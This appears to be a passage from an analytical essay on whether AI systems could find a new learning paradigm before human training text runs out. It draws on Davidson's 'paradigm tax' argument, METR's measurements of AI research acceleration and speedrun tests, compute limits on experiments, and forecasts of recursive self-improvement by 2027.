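Davidson has a better argument, which is that companies can test for transfer. Human learning evolved without any test of whether it would carry over to algebra. Companies could develop a method on programming and mathematics, try it on World of Warcraft, accounting software, government computer systems and some physical tasks, and keep changing it until it worked on all of them.

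If the new method learned as efficiently as a person, developers could quickly collect the data for most jobs. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience. Some companies would refuse to share data that gives them an advantage, but Davidson expects AI developers to pay well for it or build a separate model for each company. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

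AI systems might end the data shortage by improving language models, without finding a new paradigm. Davidson lists four possible sources of more efficient learning: better training algorithms, more learning from the prompt, better synthetic data, and entirely new paradigms. The first three could all leave human text as the main source of a model's abilities.

Davidson is less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay AI reaching that level, because there is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that shows good research judgement. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

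### The paradigm tax

Today's models learned about transformers mainly from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to questions and working programs, not from the original paper. Models have no such material to learn from when an AI system invents a new technique, and Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax".

He expects AI to match human researchers while still being worse at learning from a few examples, because it will make up for this with speed, numbers and knowledge. But much of that knowledge is about current techniques. A human researcher can understand a new method fairly well after reading one paper and experimenting for a few weeks, so an AI system might invent a method and then use it less competently than people would.

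Developers could have AI write the missing tutorials, which would take little compute. A million documents of 2,000 tokens each, written by a model with 100 billion active parameters, would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Finding out what the tutorials should say would be harder. People's writing about transformers records years of trying things and seeing what failed, and AI systems would have to do much of that work again for the new method. Davidson adds that text written by models often teaches less well than human text.

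The tax also affects which techniques companies choose. A company will adopt a new technique only if the benefit outweighs the effort of teaching its AI researchers to use it. Most of the existing writing stays useful if the technique modifies the transformer, but not if it is a learner that works quite differently. AI researchers could therefore make a company more likely to stay with language models, at least at first.

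Improving data quality is a related difficulty. Developers have improved their data partly by bringing it closer to the work of the best human experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. To go beyond that level, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or practising on harder tasks. Davidson thinks this is possible but slower than copying experts.

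### Would the tax slow every step equally?

Davidson concludes that these obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from speeding up, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. In his summary, he reasons that every new paradigm arrives without a body of writing about it, so each step takes longer by about the same proportion. If three steps of 12, 9 and 6.75 months each took 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each would still be shorter than the one before.

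He later describes the tax as slowing progress only once. He argues that it no longer applies after AI systems have learned to master concepts that people haven't written about. This description fits the purpose of the search better, since a learner that needs little data would also need few tutorials.

Neither description seems right for the first few steps. An improved transformer would still be close to what people have written about, so the tax on it should be small, but a replacement would make much of that writing useless at once. If the replacement learned from less data, the tax on later steps should then fall. The table uses invented figures to compare a constant tax with one that changes this way.

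| Step | Months with no tax | Months with a constant 50% tax | Months with a changing tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved transformer | 12.0 | 18.0 | 13.2 (10%) |
| Replacement for it | 9.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 (60%) |
| Improved replacement | 6.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 (30%) |
| Further improvement | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 (10%) |

With the changing tax, the replacement takes longer than the step before it. Each untaxed step here takes three-quarters as long as the last, so a step takes longer than the previous one whenever the tax multiplies its length by a factor over a third larger than the previous step's. The slowdown doesn't continue, because human writing that has become useless can't become any less useful, so Davidson's conclusion about the long run still holds. But the largest delay probably comes at the first real change of paradigm, which has to happen before text runs short.

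### How much research can AI do now?

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Some researchers used $23,000 worth of AI a day.

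Staff choose which tasks to delegate, so the figure doesn't mean that agents can do 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. Researchers probably keep the work they expect agents to get wrong. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23 to 46 per cent understates the progress.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and finding a new paradigm depends heavily on those decisions.

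METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much AI assistance speeds up progress. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's test results, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

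If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI raised it by a factor of about 1.7. In the simplest of the earlier forecasts, text runs out in early 2029, a little over two years away. At the faster rate, researchers would make as much progress in that time as they would in almost four years without AI.

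That calculation could easily be too generous. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Faster improvement on well-defined tasks mostly reflects better language models, which may not bring a different kind of learner any closer.

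Increases in the amount of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code that its staff add to its systems. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considers what happens if other work limits how much code researchers can use. If that work took half their time before AI, their output could at most double, even if writing code took no time. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they are also producing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, and much of it is probably worth less. In the same discussion, someone says they can test more product ideas than before but find good ones only about as often.

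### Who sets the records?

METR has also studied an open contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, where anyone can see what people and AI contribute. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. People did most of this work, although record 72 came from an AI system. Entrants mostly set the early records by adapting techniques from elsewhere, while later records depended more on original ideas. METR estimates that an original change took about eight times as much effort as a borrowed one for the same gain in speed.

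METR tested what AI could add alone by starting six models from record 78. Each had five days, 32 H100s and up to $10,000 for experiments and its own running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, roughly as much as one or two human contributions.

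METR then compared the models with people on cost, roughly estimating that people would need $2,500 in wages for each 1 per cent improvement. On budgets up to about $3,300, Opus 4.8 did at least as well as people would have for the same money. For GPT-5.5, the limit was about $2,300. On larger budgets, people would have achieved more, because the models ran out of useful ideas. METR thinks a more efficient setup would have lowered the cost of the models' gains but probably wouldn't have made them larger.

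The models mostly adjusted existing settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few numbers. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the models' ideas, but described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models. One good exception was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training text, which it made after studying how long each step took.

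A person would probably have struggled to find much in five days too, because contestants had already found most of the easy improvements. The test also leaves out the gains from people and AI working together, which may explain some of the difference from METR's findings at Anthropic. AI has also improved since the test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

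### Can AI invent a training method?

The speedrun has produced at least one invention that AI developers have since adopted widely, a 2024 optimizer called Muon, which set one of the early records. But people invented Muon. If a language model invented an equally influential training method, that would be much stronger evidence for the indirect route than any number of adjusted settings.

OpenAI may already have something closer to this. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to the company's recent insights into pretraining. Codex could have proposed a new method, or it could have run the experiments that confirmed somebody else's idea. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss is consistent with both possibilities, and also with the simpler explanation that the company was catching up on pretraining. The RL learning rule that beat human designs on Atari came from a specialised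 search, not from a language model reasoning about how to learn.

Mathematics gives more reason for optimism. In November 2026, Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field, and published about 17 million lines of code for checking the proof by computer. It would be hard to describe that work as minor tuning. If AI can contribute to a proof that people failed to find for more than 160 years, there is no obvious reason why it could never contribute a new way of learning.

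But a proof checker gives a definite answer without anyone having to train a model. When a promising learning method fails, the cause may be a wrong idea, a mistake in the code, or a test that was too small, and researchers often have to guess which before deciding whether to try again. AI systems have had far less practice at diagnosing these failures than at mathematics, and there are few written records of how good researchers do it.

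### Experiments still need chips

Using AI systems as researchers lowers the cost of generating ideas but not of running experiments. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, though the models used their chips wastefully. If a company runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each can run only a tenth as many experiments.

How much this matters depends on how large an experiment must be to show that an idea is good. At 40 per cent utilisation, half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 operations a year.

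| Compute needed to test an idea (FLOP) | Tests in a year |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 110 million |
| 10^22 | 1.1 million |
| 10^24 | 11,000 |
| 10^26 | 110 |

If a new learner shows its advantage at 10^20 FLOP, the chips would allow more experiments than people could ever work through, so a large number of AI systems working as researchers would help enormously. If the advantage appears only at 10^26 FLOP, the company gets at most 110 attempts a year if it stops all its other research. A thousand human researchers could easily think of more than 110 ideas, so compute and judgement about which ideas to test would limit progress.

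One leading speedrun contributor told METR that progress there was limited by ideas, not compute. That is encouraging because AI systems doing research could supply many ideas, but the contest's experiments take only a couple of minutes each. Davidson accepts that methods whose benefit depends on scale could plausibly stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. He classes this as a shortage of compute rather than data, but it would still delay a company trying to find a new paradigm before data runs short.

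### Forecasts for 2027

Pachocki expects AI to speed up the study of learning. According to overfeed.news, he thinks OpenAI "could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, presumably similar to the run of mathematical results in 2026. He also expects further transformative capabilities when pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, it will reach that range within three to four months. At the slower average rate since GPT-3.5, it would take six to ten months.

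The forecast is tentative ("conceivably") and is about pretraining. A rapid series of many better ways to predict text would keep language models improving and postpone a data shortage, but it would not be a paradigm shift.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI systems overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, follows by the end of that year. The project presented this scenario as plausible, not as a firm prediction.

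Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates from METR's findings at Anthropic. If faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz also notes that METR found no clear bottleneck and that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

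The last two projections both start from METR's assessment of a single company, Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. If the true acceleration there is closer to 1.1 than 2, both lose much of their support. A bottleneck could also appear only after AI has automated the easier work and most of what remains is unusual research decisions.

Even so, the indirect route has a fair chance of producing a new paradigm before text runs short. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. That is roughly a year before dense models would use up the text if today's largest training runs use 10^27 FLOP, and more than two and a half years before if they use 10^26. If the figure is 10^27, very sparse models could run short in mid-2027, before OpenAI's target. But even then, developers could keep using the models they had already trained to run experiments. They could also keep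 improving them as researchers through RL on programming and mathematics, because those subjects have verifiers and don't depend on a growing supply of human text.
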